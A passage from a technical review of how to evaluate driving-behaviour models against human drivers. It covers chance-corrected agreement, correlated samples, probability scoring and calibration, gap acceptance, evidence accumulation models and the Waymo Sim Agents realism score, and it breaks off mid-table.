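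Easy cases raise the average in other tests too. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published by researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, takes its reference decisions from what drivers actually did. Twelve vision-language models, which process images and text together, matched 98% to 99.5% of the decisions about moving obstacles, but only 55% to 71% of those about efficiency, such as changing lanes to overtake a slow vehicle. The researchers removed any driver behaviour they judged erroneous, unreasonable or illegal, so the reference decisions are a filtered sample of human driving.

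*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) fits its model only to recorded points where the pedestrian and the vehicle still had a conflict to resolve. These made up 572 of the 5,773 points from an experiment in which 27 pedestrians each crossed in front of a vehicle 20 times. The analysis also leaves out the time a pedestrian spends waiting after giving way, because every further moment of waiting would otherwise count as another decision to yield.

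### How much agreement chance would produce

If 70% of the labels are "yield", a program that always answers "yield" matches 70% of them without looking at the traffic. Huang and colleagues' tables do not give the share of each label, so their 81.73% might be far or only slightly above what such a program would score.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

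κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. To find pₑ, researchers multiply the model's share of each answer by the human share of the same answer, then add the results. If both the labels and the model's decisions are 70% "yield", pₑ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and 81.73% agreement gives κ = (0.8173 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.57. On the same assumption, the 77.12% agreement for changing interactions gives about 0.46. If both were 80% "yield", the overall kappa would fall to about 0.43. A model that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 in every case.

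Chance agreement also makes studies hard to compare. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a left-turning vehicle choose among three accelerations and the oncoming vehicle among five. Random guessing would match a third of the left-turning vehicle's decisions and a fifth of the oncoming vehicle's, compared with half when there are two labels. They also cite an accuracy of 91.5% for an earlier model of lane changes. Without the chance levels, that figure does not show that the lane-change model is more human-like than Huang and colleagues' merging model.

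Kappa can also show how well people agree with one another, which sets a realistic target for a model. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares vision models with people who answer questions about images. The best models reach a kappa of about 0.4 with the participants' consensus, while a single participant reaches 0.51 to 0.63 with the others when there is no time pressure. *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), a study of driving scenes, measured agreement between human raters before judging the model. The raters' kappa was 0.927 on whether there was a stop sign but only 0.325 on how good the visibility was at a junction.

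Judging whether a driver is yielding is probably harder than spotting a stop sign. Two people could label a sample of Huang and colleagues' merges from the video, and how often they agreed with each other and with the acceleration rule would show how far to trust the labels. A fixed rule always gives the same label for the same motion, but that label can still be wrong.

### Why 11,583 points are fewer than they seem

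The recordings have 25 frames per second, so if the data points are successive frames, an average test sequence of 62 points lasts about 2.5 s. A driver who is braking in one frame is almost certainly still braking 0.04 s later, so the second frame adds little information.

If all 11,583 points were independent, the 95% margin of error on 81.73% would be about ±0.7 percentage points. In the worst case, where every frame in a sequence repeats the same success or failure, there are only 188 independent observations and the margin is about ±5.5 points. The same worst-case calculation gives ±17 points for the 25 test-car sequences. The drop from 81.73% on the motorway recordings to 72.73% with the test cars could therefore be due to chance. Researchers can estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole encounters, instead of single frames, and recalculating the matching rate each time.

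Because successive frames are similar, a very simple rule can also score well. Suppose the label changes four times in a sequence of 62 frames. A rule that repeats the previous frame's label is right on 57 of the 61 frames after the first, or 93%. The rule would be a fair baseline for the game, because the game also starts from the vehicle's current acceleration, which largely determines the label.

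Huang and colleagues instead compare their method with versions of the same game that have fixed weights. In one merge, they give the main-road vehicle's safety-related terms a weight of 0.8 in one version and 0.2 in another, with the corresponding change for the ramp vehicle. For the test cars, they use three fixed sets of weights. In the plotted encounters, the game follows the labels more closely with adaptive weights than with fixed ones, but they report no matching rates for the fixed weights. A single set of weights fitted to all the training data would be a stronger baseline, as would a rule that lets the vehicle with the shorter arrival time go first.

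### What is lost when a probability becomes a choice

The matching rate counts a yield probability of 51% and one of 99% as the same decision. If 80% of drivers yield in a set of situations, three models that give yielding a probability of 55%, 80% and 99% in each situation all have a matching rate of 80%, but only the second predicts the correct share of drivers who yield.

The Brier score distinguishes between the three models. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of yielding and the outcome, which is 1 for yielding and 0 for going, so lower is better. The models score 0.22, 0.16 and 0.20. A planner that relied on the third would treat the other driver as almost certain to yield, and would be wrong one time in five.

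The matching rate can even favour a less realistic model. If 70% of drivers yield in a given situation, a model that always yields matches 70% of them. A model that yields at random 70% of the time reproduces the human mix exactly but matches only 58%, because it often goes when the recorded driver yielded. The rate is therefore a poor way to judge sim agents, which have to reproduce that mix.

The rate also gives equal weight to errors with very different consequences. Huang and colleagues' model disagreed with the labels at 2,116 points. Yielding where the human driver went usually causes a delay, while going where the human driver yielded could cause a collision. A table of the four combinations of model decision and human label would show which error was more common and supply the shares needed to calculate kappa.

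### What the zero safety violations show

For the test cars, Huang and colleagues report a safety violation rate of 0% and a matching rate of 72.73%, and suggest that the method could reduce collisions. Experienced drivers drove all three cars through arranged manoeuvres on a motorway at around 80 km/h. The researchers then applied the model to the recorded motion and compared its decisions with the labels. The model did not control any of the cars, so the absence of collisions reflects how the human drivers drove.

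*HAIM-DRL* (2024), which Huang and colleagues cite for this metric, instead had a trained program drive a simulated car and counted each collision with a vehicle or obstacle as a violation. The program averaged 0.76 violations per run, compared with 0.03 for a human expert. The program's decisions could cause collisions, so this figure does measure how safely it drove.

Even if the model had controlled the test cars, 25 sequences would be too few to show that violations are rare. If the sequences are independent and the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violation is (1 − p)²⁵, which is 5% when p is about 11%. A rate as high as one violation in nine merges is therefore still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. The paper also mentions only 13 usable recordings of lane changes. If the 25 sequences come from those recordings, they are not independent, and counting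 each recording as one observation raises the limit to about 21%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 merges without a violation.

Researchers can still use a recording for a limited safety check by examining what the system proposed. *COR-MP* (2024) compared a planner's proposals with the driver's decisions during a 45-minute road test and found no proposals that could have led to a collision or broken a traffic rule. To run the same check on Huang and colleagues' data, researchers would focus mainly on the roughly 27% of points where the model disagreed with the human driver, and simulate what would have happened if the vehicle had followed the model. The points where they agreed are less informative about safety, because the driver made the same decision and did not crash.

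### More informative comparisons

Recent papers still take decision labels from recorded motion, but often from a longer stretch of it. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) compares a vehicle's speed with its speed 3 s later. If the vehicle stops or loses more than 1 m/s, the label falls under "yield", and otherwise under "no yield". Under this rule, the ramp driver who accelerates and then eases off counts as going throughout. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) likewise bases its labels on the next 3 s. *DriveMA* (2026) includes a "keep" category for small changes in speed, so slight noise is less likely to cause steady driving to be labeled as yielding.

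A longer window does not show why a driver braked. *DriveFoundry* (2026) argues that a single label per frame does not capture the cause of a decision, and proposes recording which objects prompted each decision and when it applies. With these labels, researchers could exclude cases where a main-road driver slowed for a lorry, or score them separately.

Every model also needs to make its prediction at the same point in the encounter. A model that sees the first half-second of braking has an easier task than one that must predict before braking starts. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) uses a testing framework that fixes when each prediction takes place and which encounters are available for training. A study can then report the matching rate at, say, one and two seconds before the merge. In their merging experiment with language models, Mohammad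 and colleagues record which vehicle merges first instead of labeling each frame. This gives one decision per encounter and needs no rule about jerk.

Even a correct label may not be the only reasonable decision. In their training data, Zhang and colleagues found that 77.5% of the labelled frames allowed at least two of four decisions: stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate. They counted a decision as allowed if it broke no traffic rule and caused no collision when the other road users moved as recorded. The figure comes from a simulated expert driver, and the other vehicles could not react, so it is only a rough guide to real traffic. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a junction with two valid routes, where a model that took the unrecorded route scored 0.360 and one that followed the recorded route scored 1.000.

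In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) allow for this by accepting any of several decisions for each scene. They inserted rare objects, such as fallen trees, into images of ordinary roads, and three reviewers listed the acceptable responses. The three lists were identical for 78.5% of the original scenes, and the reviewers settled the rest by discussion. Tang and colleagues also report that, on their driving recordings, a baseline that always slows down and keeps to the lane would match 24.7% of the decisions, compared with 52.8% for their final model.

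A higher matching rate can come with worse decisions. When Tang and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on driving recordings in the standard way, its matching rate on new recordings rose from 12.4% to 58.3%, but its share of acceptable decisions in scenes with rare objects fell from 50.3% to 32.4%. The model apparently learned the common responses but lost general knowledge about unusual objects. They warn that even the share of acceptable decisions is not evidence of safety, because the test uses still images and the model's choice has no consequences.

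Other researchers grade the actions that the driver did not take. *nuReasoning* (2026) labels them as safe, suboptimal or unsafe, which distinguishes a harmless disagreement with the driver from a dangerous one. These labels are experts' judgements about what would have happened. *BranchDrive* (2026) instead simulates the vehicle carrying out several different decisions from closely matched starting situations, so that researchers can compare the results.

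Researchers also need to check that the vehicle carries out the decision they scored. Some newer systems produce a decision in words together with a planned path, and the two can conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that in one such system, MindDrive, the stated decision contradicted the planned path in the vast majority of frames. A matching rate based on MindDrive's stated decisions would therefore be a very poor measure of how it drives. In their own system, which they trained to follow its stated decisions, the share of contradictions was 1.8%.

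## Comparing decision probabilities across traffic situations

Huang and colleagues' matching rate depended heavily on how many easy merges were in the test data. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping encounters by situation and measuring how often drivers make a particular decision in each group. For example, they can plot the share of drivers who go first against lead time and check whether a model produces a similar curve. The same method works for the share of drivers who accept a gap of a given size, or who change lanes at a given time to collision (the time until a vehicle would hit the one ahead if both kept their speed). These curves combine many encounters, unlike Huang and colleagues' probability curves, which follow a single encounter over time.

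### Reading a probability curve

Researchers usually fit a logistic curve to the data. According to *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), which mainly concerns the gaps drivers accept in front of automated vehicles, classical models of this kind relate acceptance to gap size, relative speed and the driver's urgency. With lead time T as the only input, the curve is:

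P(go first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁T))

The value of β₁ determines how steep the curve is, and the probability is 50% where T = −β₀/β₁. Suppose that β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 2 per second. In the merge described earlier, the ramp vehicle has a lead of 1.0 s, so 88% of ramp drivers would go first. The share would be 73% with a lead of 0.5 s, 50% with no lead, and 12% if the main-road vehicle were 1.0 s ahead. Ramp drivers who have to give way may want a larger lead, which would make β₀ negative. If β₀ is −1, the curve is just as steep but reaches 50% at a lead of 0.5 s, and only 73% go first with a lead of 1.0 s.

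A planner whose curve reaches 50% at a smaller lead than the human curve is more assertive than people. If its curve is flatter than the human one, lead time has less influence on its decisions than on theirs. Both comparisons require enough encounters at each lead time, because with only 20, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

Speed also affects who goes first. In their simulator experiment, Siebinga and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for the left driver's probability of going first, using that driver's projected lead at the merge point in metres (coefficient 1.15) and speed advantage in metres per second (coefficient −3.41). Being 1 m/s faster therefore reduced a driver's chance of going first by as much as losing about 3 m of lead. When both vehicles would reach the merge point at the same moment, the fitted probability of going first is 50% for a driver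 at equal speed but only 6% for one who is 0.8 m/s faster, ignoring a small left-right bias. Lead time is zero in both cases, so it cannot capture this difference on its own. The effect probably arises because, in most of the tested situations, the faster driver was still behind the other vehicle when the drivers gained control. These coefficients apply to leads of up to 4 m and speed differences of up to 0.8 m/s, so they cannot be used for the ramp merge, where the lead is 25 m.

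Mohammad and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the language models that drove this merge. In their analysis, o3 had the same coefficient for projected lead as people (1.11), but its coefficient for speed was only −0.57, compared with −3.30 for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's speed coefficient was +2.12, so the faster vehicle was more likely to go first. If both vehicles would arrive simultaneously and one is 0.8 m/s faster, these coefficients give the faster vehicle a probability of going first of about 7% for people, 39% for o3 and 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller number of trials does not explain o3's result, because the 95% interval for its speed coefficient runs from about −1.6 to 0.4, which excludes the human value. When Mohammad and colleagues stopped giving o3 its previous acceleration plan, it responded to speed as people do, so the result depends on the prompt as well as the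 model.

A purpose-built model came closer to human behaviour. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) reports that its simulated drivers reproduced both effects, although speed influenced them less than it did human drivers.

### Three motorway behaviours in *Beyond RMSE*

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, tested whether models with a low position error also reproduce human decisions. They used the NGSIM recordings from the I-80 and US-101 motorways and trained three models on the same part of the data. Each model received 3 s of a vehicle's movement and predicted the next 5 s:

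- CSP-LSTM is a neural network that also uses the recent paths of surrounding vehicles.
- IPBT combines candidate paths and speed profiles, then revises its predictions if vehicles would collide.
- BIP-KM infers a vehicle's destination from its past movement and ignores all other vehicles.

The behavioural tests used vehicles outside the training data, including 147 that joined I-80 from a ramp and 111 that joined US-101.

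The researchers first examined which vehicle passes the merge point first. They calculated the ramp vehicle's lead time at five moments, from 1 to 5 s before it completed the merge. In the recordings, a vehicle with a clear lead always passed first. All three models reproduced the human curve on both motorways, with an R² above 0.99. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared differences between the model and human curves to the summed squared deviations of the human curve from its average, so a perfect match gives 1.

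This is weak evidence that the models capture interaction. BIP-KM did as well as the others without information about the other vehicle, because a vehicle that is 3 s ahead will usually arrive first whatever the other driver does. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths, which already included their drivers' responses. R² also gives little weight to close encounters. Suppose researchers compare the model and human curves at whole-second leads from −5 to 5 s, and the human share is 0% for every negative lead, 50% at zero and 100% for every positive lead. A model that is 15 percentage points off at zero and correct elsewhere still has an R² of 0.991, although zero is the only point where the drivers have to negotiate.

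The next behaviour was the courtesy lane change, in which a main-road driver moves over to make room. Srinivasan and colleagues could not observe the drivers' motives, so they counted every lane change by the main-road vehicle before the merge. They defined a conflict as a situation in which the two vehicles would arrive within 1 s of each other. On US-101, human drivers changed lanes significantly more often in conflicts than in other situations when lane changes were counted over the 5 s before the merge (p = 0.0367, Fisher's exact test). None of the three models showed a significant difference. On I-80, human drivers showed no significant difference either, perhaps because heavier traffic left less room to move over.

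Srinivasan and colleagues also plotted how often vehicles moved to a faster lane against their time to collision with the vehicle ahead. On US-101, drivers moved to a faster lane more often when they were closing in on the vehicle ahead. CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM reproduced much of this pattern, while IPBT's curve was nearly flat. On I-80, the human curve was flat. CSP-LSTM and IPBT were closer to it than BIP-KM, which predicted too many lane changes, but none matched it well beyond the first second.

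The position errors revealed none of this. The table gives the root mean square error in metres.

| Time ahead | CSP-LSTM | IPBT | BIP-KM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.57 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| 2 s | 1.26 | 1.97 | 1.55 |
| 3 s | 2.10 | 2.98 | 2.81 |
| 4 s | 3.17 | 4.22 | 4.37 |
| 5 s | 4.49 | 5.62 | 6.21 |

CSP-LSTM had the lowest error throughout, yet it predicted the fewest lane changes by main-road vehicles near a merge. BIP-KM had the highest error at 5 s but matched the passing order as well as the others. Lane changes have little effect on the error because they are uncommon and short compared with the distances travelled along the road. If 5% of vehicles moved one lane, about 3.7 m sideways, and CSP-LSTM missed all of these lane changes, correcting the sideways errors would reduce its error at 5 s from 4.49 to about 4.41 m, far less than the differences between the models.

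The models also came too close to other vehicles more often than human drivers did. Srinivasan and colleagues added a margin of 0.3 m around each vehicle and counted overlaps. These counts are less reliable than the lane-change results, because the other vehicles could not move away from the predicted one and NGSIM's position errors can be several times larger than the margin.

### How far the courtesy result goes

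The human effect that the models failed to reproduce is uncertain. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five time windows on each of two motorways, and only one of the ten human comparisons was significant. If there were no real effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 40%. The windows overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but the result needs confirmation on other recordings. Srinivasan and colleagues also compared conflicts with other situations separately for people and for each model, and did not test whether the increase in lane changes was smaller for the models than for people.

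Another limitation is that the analysis used only each model's most likely path. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to a lane change in each of 100 encounters. The predicted average is 30 lane changes, but the most likely path stays in the lane every time, so this method would count none. IPBT and BIP-KM both assign probabilities to several paths, and some of their apparent failures may arise because the analysis ignored the less likely ones.

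The recordings date from the 2000s and the models from 2022 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models perform. However, later work has found similar gaps between position error and behaviour. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) tested a newer prediction model in a simulated junction and found that it broke traffic rules despite its low position error. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), a model trained to copy recorded actions generally did well when the vehicle went first but failed to reproduce encounters where the pedestrian went first. In one case, its vehicle stopped for a pedestrian who had already crossed. In *STEP*, a platform for testing prediction models, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) report that predicting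 all road users jointly improves predictions of interactions. A model such as BIP-KM, which treats each vehicle separately, can therefore match passing order and still miss important parts of the interaction.

### Scoring probabilities

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026, *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*). For example, the driver should go first in about 70% of the encounters where the model gives that outcome a probability of 70%.

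Suppose researchers observe 100 merges in which the ramp vehicle is 0.5 s behind, and the ramp driver goes first in 30 of them. In another 100 merges, the ramp vehicle is 1.0 s ahead, and the ramp driver goes first in 90. The table compares three models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of going first, 0.5 s behind | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| Probability of going first, 1.0 s ahead | 90% | 99% | 60% |
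| Matching rate | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.240 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.468 | 0.702 | 0.673 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

Models A and B both choose to yield when the ramp vehicle is behind and to go first when it is ahead, so their matching rates are equal. But model B is overconfident, because it assigns only a 5% probability to going first when the ramp vehicle is behind, although 30% of drivers do so.

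The Brier score, introduced in the previous section, detects this difference, and so does the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the driver did, and lower is better. Both are proper scores, so a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true probability. For example, in the merges where 30% of drivers go first, a model that predicts going first with probability q has an expected Brier score of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is lowest at q = 0.3.

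The two scores disagree about whether model B or model C is worse. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and it becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that happens. This strictness may be necessary if a planner relies on correct predictions of rare events, but it also means a few mislabelled encounters can dominate the result.

Researchers calculate the expected calibration error by grouping predictions with similar probabilities, finding the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averaging the differences. Model C has a flat curve because it predicts 60% in both situations. Its error by this measure is zero, since 60% of all the drivers go first, but it is wrong by 30 percentage points in each situation. Good overall calibration therefore doesn't show that a model responds to traffic as people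 do, and researchers should also check calibration separately at different lead times.

A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) applies to crash reports, separates these two problems. It starts with the score for always predicting the overall frequency, here 0.24, then subtracts the amount by which the model's groups differ in observed frequency and adds a penalty for miscalibration. This gives 0.24 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.15 for model A and 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.035 = 0.185 for model B. Model C gets no reduction because it puts every encounter in the same group.

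The same paper describes the calibration slope, which shows whether the probabilities are too extreme. Researchers fit a logistic curve to the outcomes, using the model's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the input. A slope of 1 with an intercept of 0 indicates good calibration, and a slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. Model B's slope is about 0.40.

Overconfidence is often easy to reduce with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant chosen on separate data. Dividing model B's log-odds by 2 changes its probabilities from 5% and 99% to about 19% and 91%, without changing its choices. Kılınç and colleagues cite a driving study in which this method reduced the expected calibration error from 0.043 to 0.038 while accuracy stayed the same. They warn that a miscalibrated prediction can make a planner too cautious or too bold.

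### Testing models on gap acceptance

*Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios* (Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov, 2022) presents a common test for models that predict whether a human driver will enter a gap in front of an automated vehicle with right of way. Recorded or simulated vehicles stand in for the automated one. The driver accepts the gap by entering the shared space first. The models must make their predictions at a fixed moment, such as when the gap opens or just before the last point at which the automated vehicle could still brake safely.

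The researchers compared six models on lane changes from highD, roundabout entries from a similar German dataset, and left turns in a driving simulator. In the unfiltered lane-change data, drivers rejected 7,026 of 8,432 gaps, so always predicting rejection would be right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen accepted gap a higher acceptance probability than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it cannot detect miscalibration. Models A and B in the table above both have an AUC of 0.81.

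Simple logistic regression had the best AUC in all 16 comparisons where the researchers chose the test cases at random. More complex models, including two neural networks that predict whole paths, did no better, possibly because the datasets were small. Performance generally fell when the test set instead contained the most surprising decisions, such as accepting a very small gap or rejecting a very large one.

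For predictions at the last useful moment, Schumann and colleagues tested how much unnecessary braking a model could prevent without ever missing a driver who enters the gap. They lowered the threshold for predicting acceptance until the model caught every accepted gap, then counted how many rejected gaps it still identified. On the most surprising cases, no model did substantially better than chance on both the roundabout and left-turn data. A model with a good average score could therefore still be unreliable where a mistake would be most dangerous. The measure is demanding because a single unusual driver can sharply lower a model's score, and the roundabout data contained only 33 gaps accepted this late. STEP extends this benchmark to 12 datasets and can also score the calibration of yielding predictions at roundabouts.

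### Different drivers behind the same curve

A curve for a whole population does not show how any individual behaves. Suppose half of all drivers accept any gap of at least 3 s and the other half require at least 5 s. Then 50% of drivers accept a 4 s gap. The share would also be 50% if all drivers were identical and each had a 50% chance of accepting that gap. A model of either population would match the human share at 4 s.

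The rest of the curve may not distinguish drivers with different fixed minimum gaps from identical drivers who choose at random. In this example, jumps in the share at 3 s and 5 s would be a clue. But if the fixed minimums follow a logistic distribution across the population, the curve is exactly logistic, and identical drivers who choose at random could produce the same curve.

Repeated decisions by the same driver distinguish the two cases. If each driver faces two 4 s gaps, everyone in the mixed population makes the same decision both times. Among identical drivers who choose at random, half accept one gap and reject the other. With ten gaps per driver, about 0.2% of the random drivers would accept or reject all ten.

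The difference affects simulated traffic. Suppose drivers wait at a junction while a series of 4 s gaps goes past. If each driver chooses at random every time, 97% have gone by the fifth gap. In the mixed population, half go at the first gap and the rest are still waiting after the fifth, so the queue behind them keeps growing. A simulated driver that makes a new random choice at every gap could therefore match the population curve and still produce the wrong delays.

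Motorway recordings usually capture each driver in only one merge, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of the drivers from the effect of the situation. Siebinga and colleagues' experiment can, at least in part, because each of the nine pairs faced every situation ten times. In five of the ten situations where one driver had an advantage, the same driver went first in every collision-free trial, regardless of the pair. Differences between pairs mattered more when neither driver had a lead or a speed advantage. The fitted probability that the left driver went first then ranged from 24% for one pair to 54% for another. This variation is partly specific to the experiment, because the two drivers in each pair merged against each other 110 times and could learn what to expect.

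### Models that also predict decision time

Decision times provide another way to separate models with the same probability curve. Evidence accumulation models assume that a driver gathers noisy evidence for going or yielding until the total reaches a boundary. In the simplest version, the total starts at zero and changes at an average rate v, called the drift, with random noise of size σ. The driver goes if it reaches a and yields if it reaches −a. With constant drift:

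- P(go) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/σ²))
- Average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/σ²)

If the drift increases in proportion to the lead time, the first formula gives the same logistic curve as before. The second also predicts how long the decision takes. With σ = 1, a driver with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1 goes 88% of the time and takes 0.76 s on average to decide. A more cautious driver with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2 also goes 88% of the time but takes about 3.05 s on average. In the merge described earlier, the ramp vehicle reaches the merge point after 3.0 s, so the more cautious driver would often still be undecided when it got there.

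These models also predict that people take longest to decide when the evidence is evenly balanced. Siebinga and colleagues found a similar pattern in the time it took two drivers to leave a collision course. The median time was longest when neither driver had an advantage and shortest when one was ahead and both were driving at the same speed. These times include how long the vehicles took to respond, so they measure decision time only indirectly.

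In real traffic, the evidence changes as vehicles approach, so most models let the drift vary. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to traffic. It describes a left-turn experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues in which a model with a fixed boundary reproduced drivers' choices, but only one with a decreasing boundary also reproduced their response times. A decreasing boundary means drivers need less evidence as the gap closes. For overtaking, *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (2023) used decreasing boundaries, but a later study found that a fixed boundary fitted the same data about as well.

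Even choices and response times together may not identify the decision process. *Are you sure?* (Bontje and colleagues, 2024) compared two models, one with a single running total of evidence and one in which separate totals for going and waiting race each other. It reported that drivers' choices and response times could not distinguish the models, but their confidence ratings favoured the single total.

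Adding decision time does not always improve a model's predictions. In one comparison of pedestrian crossings, an accumulation model reused without refitting matched the data in fewer conditions than a simpler choice model. Most of the publications in the review did not test their models beyond the data used for fitting, and most of those that estimated parameters combined all participants. Combining participants can hide differences between drivers, because a model with a single set of parameters can only represent those differences as randomness within each driver. At least one author of the review also co-wrote 23 of the 28 publications, so independent tests on new drivers would considerably strengthen the evidence.

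## Scoring simulated traffic against recorded traffic

Road users in a simulated street scene accelerate, brake and give way to one another over several seconds. Testing one quantity or decision at a time is slow, and good results on each test do not guarantee a believable scene. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali and colleagues launched in 2023, combines several measurements into one realism score. The simulation runs in closed loop, so road users respond to one another's simulated movements, but the challenge still scores them against recorded traffic.

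### From 32 simulated runs to one score

Each test scenario is a 9.1 s recording at ten frames per second. Entrants receive a map and the first 1.1 s, and their model continues the scene for 8 s, or 80 time steps. It has to move every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian present at the handover, up to 128 in all, including Waymo's own vehicle. Entrants simulate each scenario 32 times and upload the resulting paths. Waymo then calculates the score in five steps:

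1. It takes nine measurements of each road user. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, angular speed (how fast the heading changes) and angular acceleration. Three describe interaction: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether there is a collision. The last two are the distance to the road edge and whether the road user leaves the road.
2. For each measurement, it sorts the simulated values into a histogram. With 32 runs of 80 steps, there are 2,560 values per road user.
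3. At each time step, it finds the bin that contains the recorded value and notes what share of the simulated values fall in that bin.
4. It takes the geometric mean of these shares over all time steps. The result is the likelihood of the recording for that measurement.
5. It takes a weighted average of the nine likelihoods, then averages the result over all scenarios.

If p(k) is the share of simulated values in bin k, kₜ is the bin that contains the recorded value at step t, and T is the number of steps, then:

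- Likelihood for one measurement: m = [p(k₁) × p(k₂) × … × p(k_T)]^(1/T)
- Score for one scenario: w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₉m₉

For collisions and road departures, each run instead counts only as "yes" or "no" for the whole 8 s, so the histogram has two bins and 32 values.

As a small example, the table shows the speed of the ramp vehicle in the merge described earlier, with 20 simulated speeds from four runs of five steps each and the five recorded speeds.

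| Speed (m/s) | Simulated values | Share of simulated values | Recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 18 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 18 to 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 20 to 22 | 5 | 0.25 | 2 |

The likelihood is (0.5³ × 0.25²)^(1/5), or about 0.38. Because the shares are multiplied, a single surprising value can lower the likelihood sharply. If the recorded driver had spent one of the two faster steps at 23 m/s, a speed that no simulated vehicle reached, the likelihood would fall to about 0.17. It would not fall to zero, because Waymo adds 0.1 to the count in every bin.

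The bins also have hard edges, so a recorded speed of 19.9 m/s gets a share of 0.50 and one of 20.1 m/s gets 0.25, although the two speeds are practically the same. Cornelisse found jumps of this kind in the benchmark's measurements of distance to the nearest object (*How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*).

The score excludes displacement error. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts this as an advantage, because the score measures a scene's plausibility by several criteria instead of by position alone. Displacement error and the realism score can rank models differently. In the 2023 results, the winning entry, MVTE, had an average displacement error of 3.9 m and a realism score of 0.645. A version of Wayformer, a motion prediction model, had a lower error of 2.5 m but scored only 0.575.

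### Why a copy of the recording scored only 0.722

Montali and colleagues chose to ignore when each value occurs. Otherwise, a simulated driver who braked half a second later than the recorded one would count as unrealistic.

As a result, a perfect copy of the recording does not score 1. If all the runs in the example repeated the recorded speeds, 60% of the simulated values would be in the middle bin and 40% in the top bin, so the likelihood would be 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4, or about 0.51. If Waymo compared each recorded value only with simulated values from the same time step, the copy would score 1.

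A copy of a recording scores lower the more the driver's values vary during the 8 s. Montali and colleagues submitted 32 copies of each recording, which scored 0.722 overall, 0.561 for speed and 0.330 for acceleration. A vehicle whose acceleration was spread evenly over three bins would score 0.333, so the acceleration score is about what ordinary variation in driving plus measurement noise would produce. The copies scored 1.000 on collisions and road departures, where each run has a single value.

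Apart from the small effect of the added 0.1, no simulation can score higher than the copy, because a set of values is always most likely under its own histogram. Even a perfect simulator would score lower. If half of all drivers go and half yield in a particular merge, half of the simulator's runs should differ from what the recorded driver did. If going and yielding produced speeds in entirely different bins, the simulator's likelihood for speed would be half that of the copy. Nobody knows what a perfect simulator would score on the real scenarios, so the gap between a model's score and the copy's does not measure the model's error.

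Like the histogram distances described earlier, a score that ignores time can miss a hesitation that makes a ramp driver lose the chance to go first.

None of the nine measurements records who goes first. In the 2023 version, time to collision applies only to a vehicle following another, so it does not register two vehicles approaching the same merge point from different lanes. The measurement also separates good and bad traffic poorly. Road users placed at random scored 0.734, compared with 0.881 for the copied recording, probably because most road users are not closing in on a vehicle ahead most of the time.

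### Varied runs and identical runs

Montali and colleagues report that 32 different runs from Wayformer scored 11% better than its most likely run repeated 32 times. They conclude that the benchmark gives higher scores to models that produce diverse futures. In the versions that replanned ten times a second, the different runs scored 25% better (0.421 against 0.338).

Nearly two thirds of that larger gain comes from the collision and road-departure terms. If all 32 runs repeat a path that ends in a collision, the recorded outcome of no collision gets almost no probability. Varied runs usually include some that avoid the collision, which gives the recorded outcome more probability. The gain is therefore only weak evidence that the varied runs reproduced the range of human decisions.

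The formula can even give simulated traffic a higher score for having too little variety. Suppose 70% of drivers go in a given merge, the speeds for going and yielding never share a bin, and each scenario has only one road user to score. The table shows the likelihood for speed as a fraction of the copied recording's likelihood.

| Simulator | Recorded driver went (70%) | Recorded driver yielded (30%) | Average |
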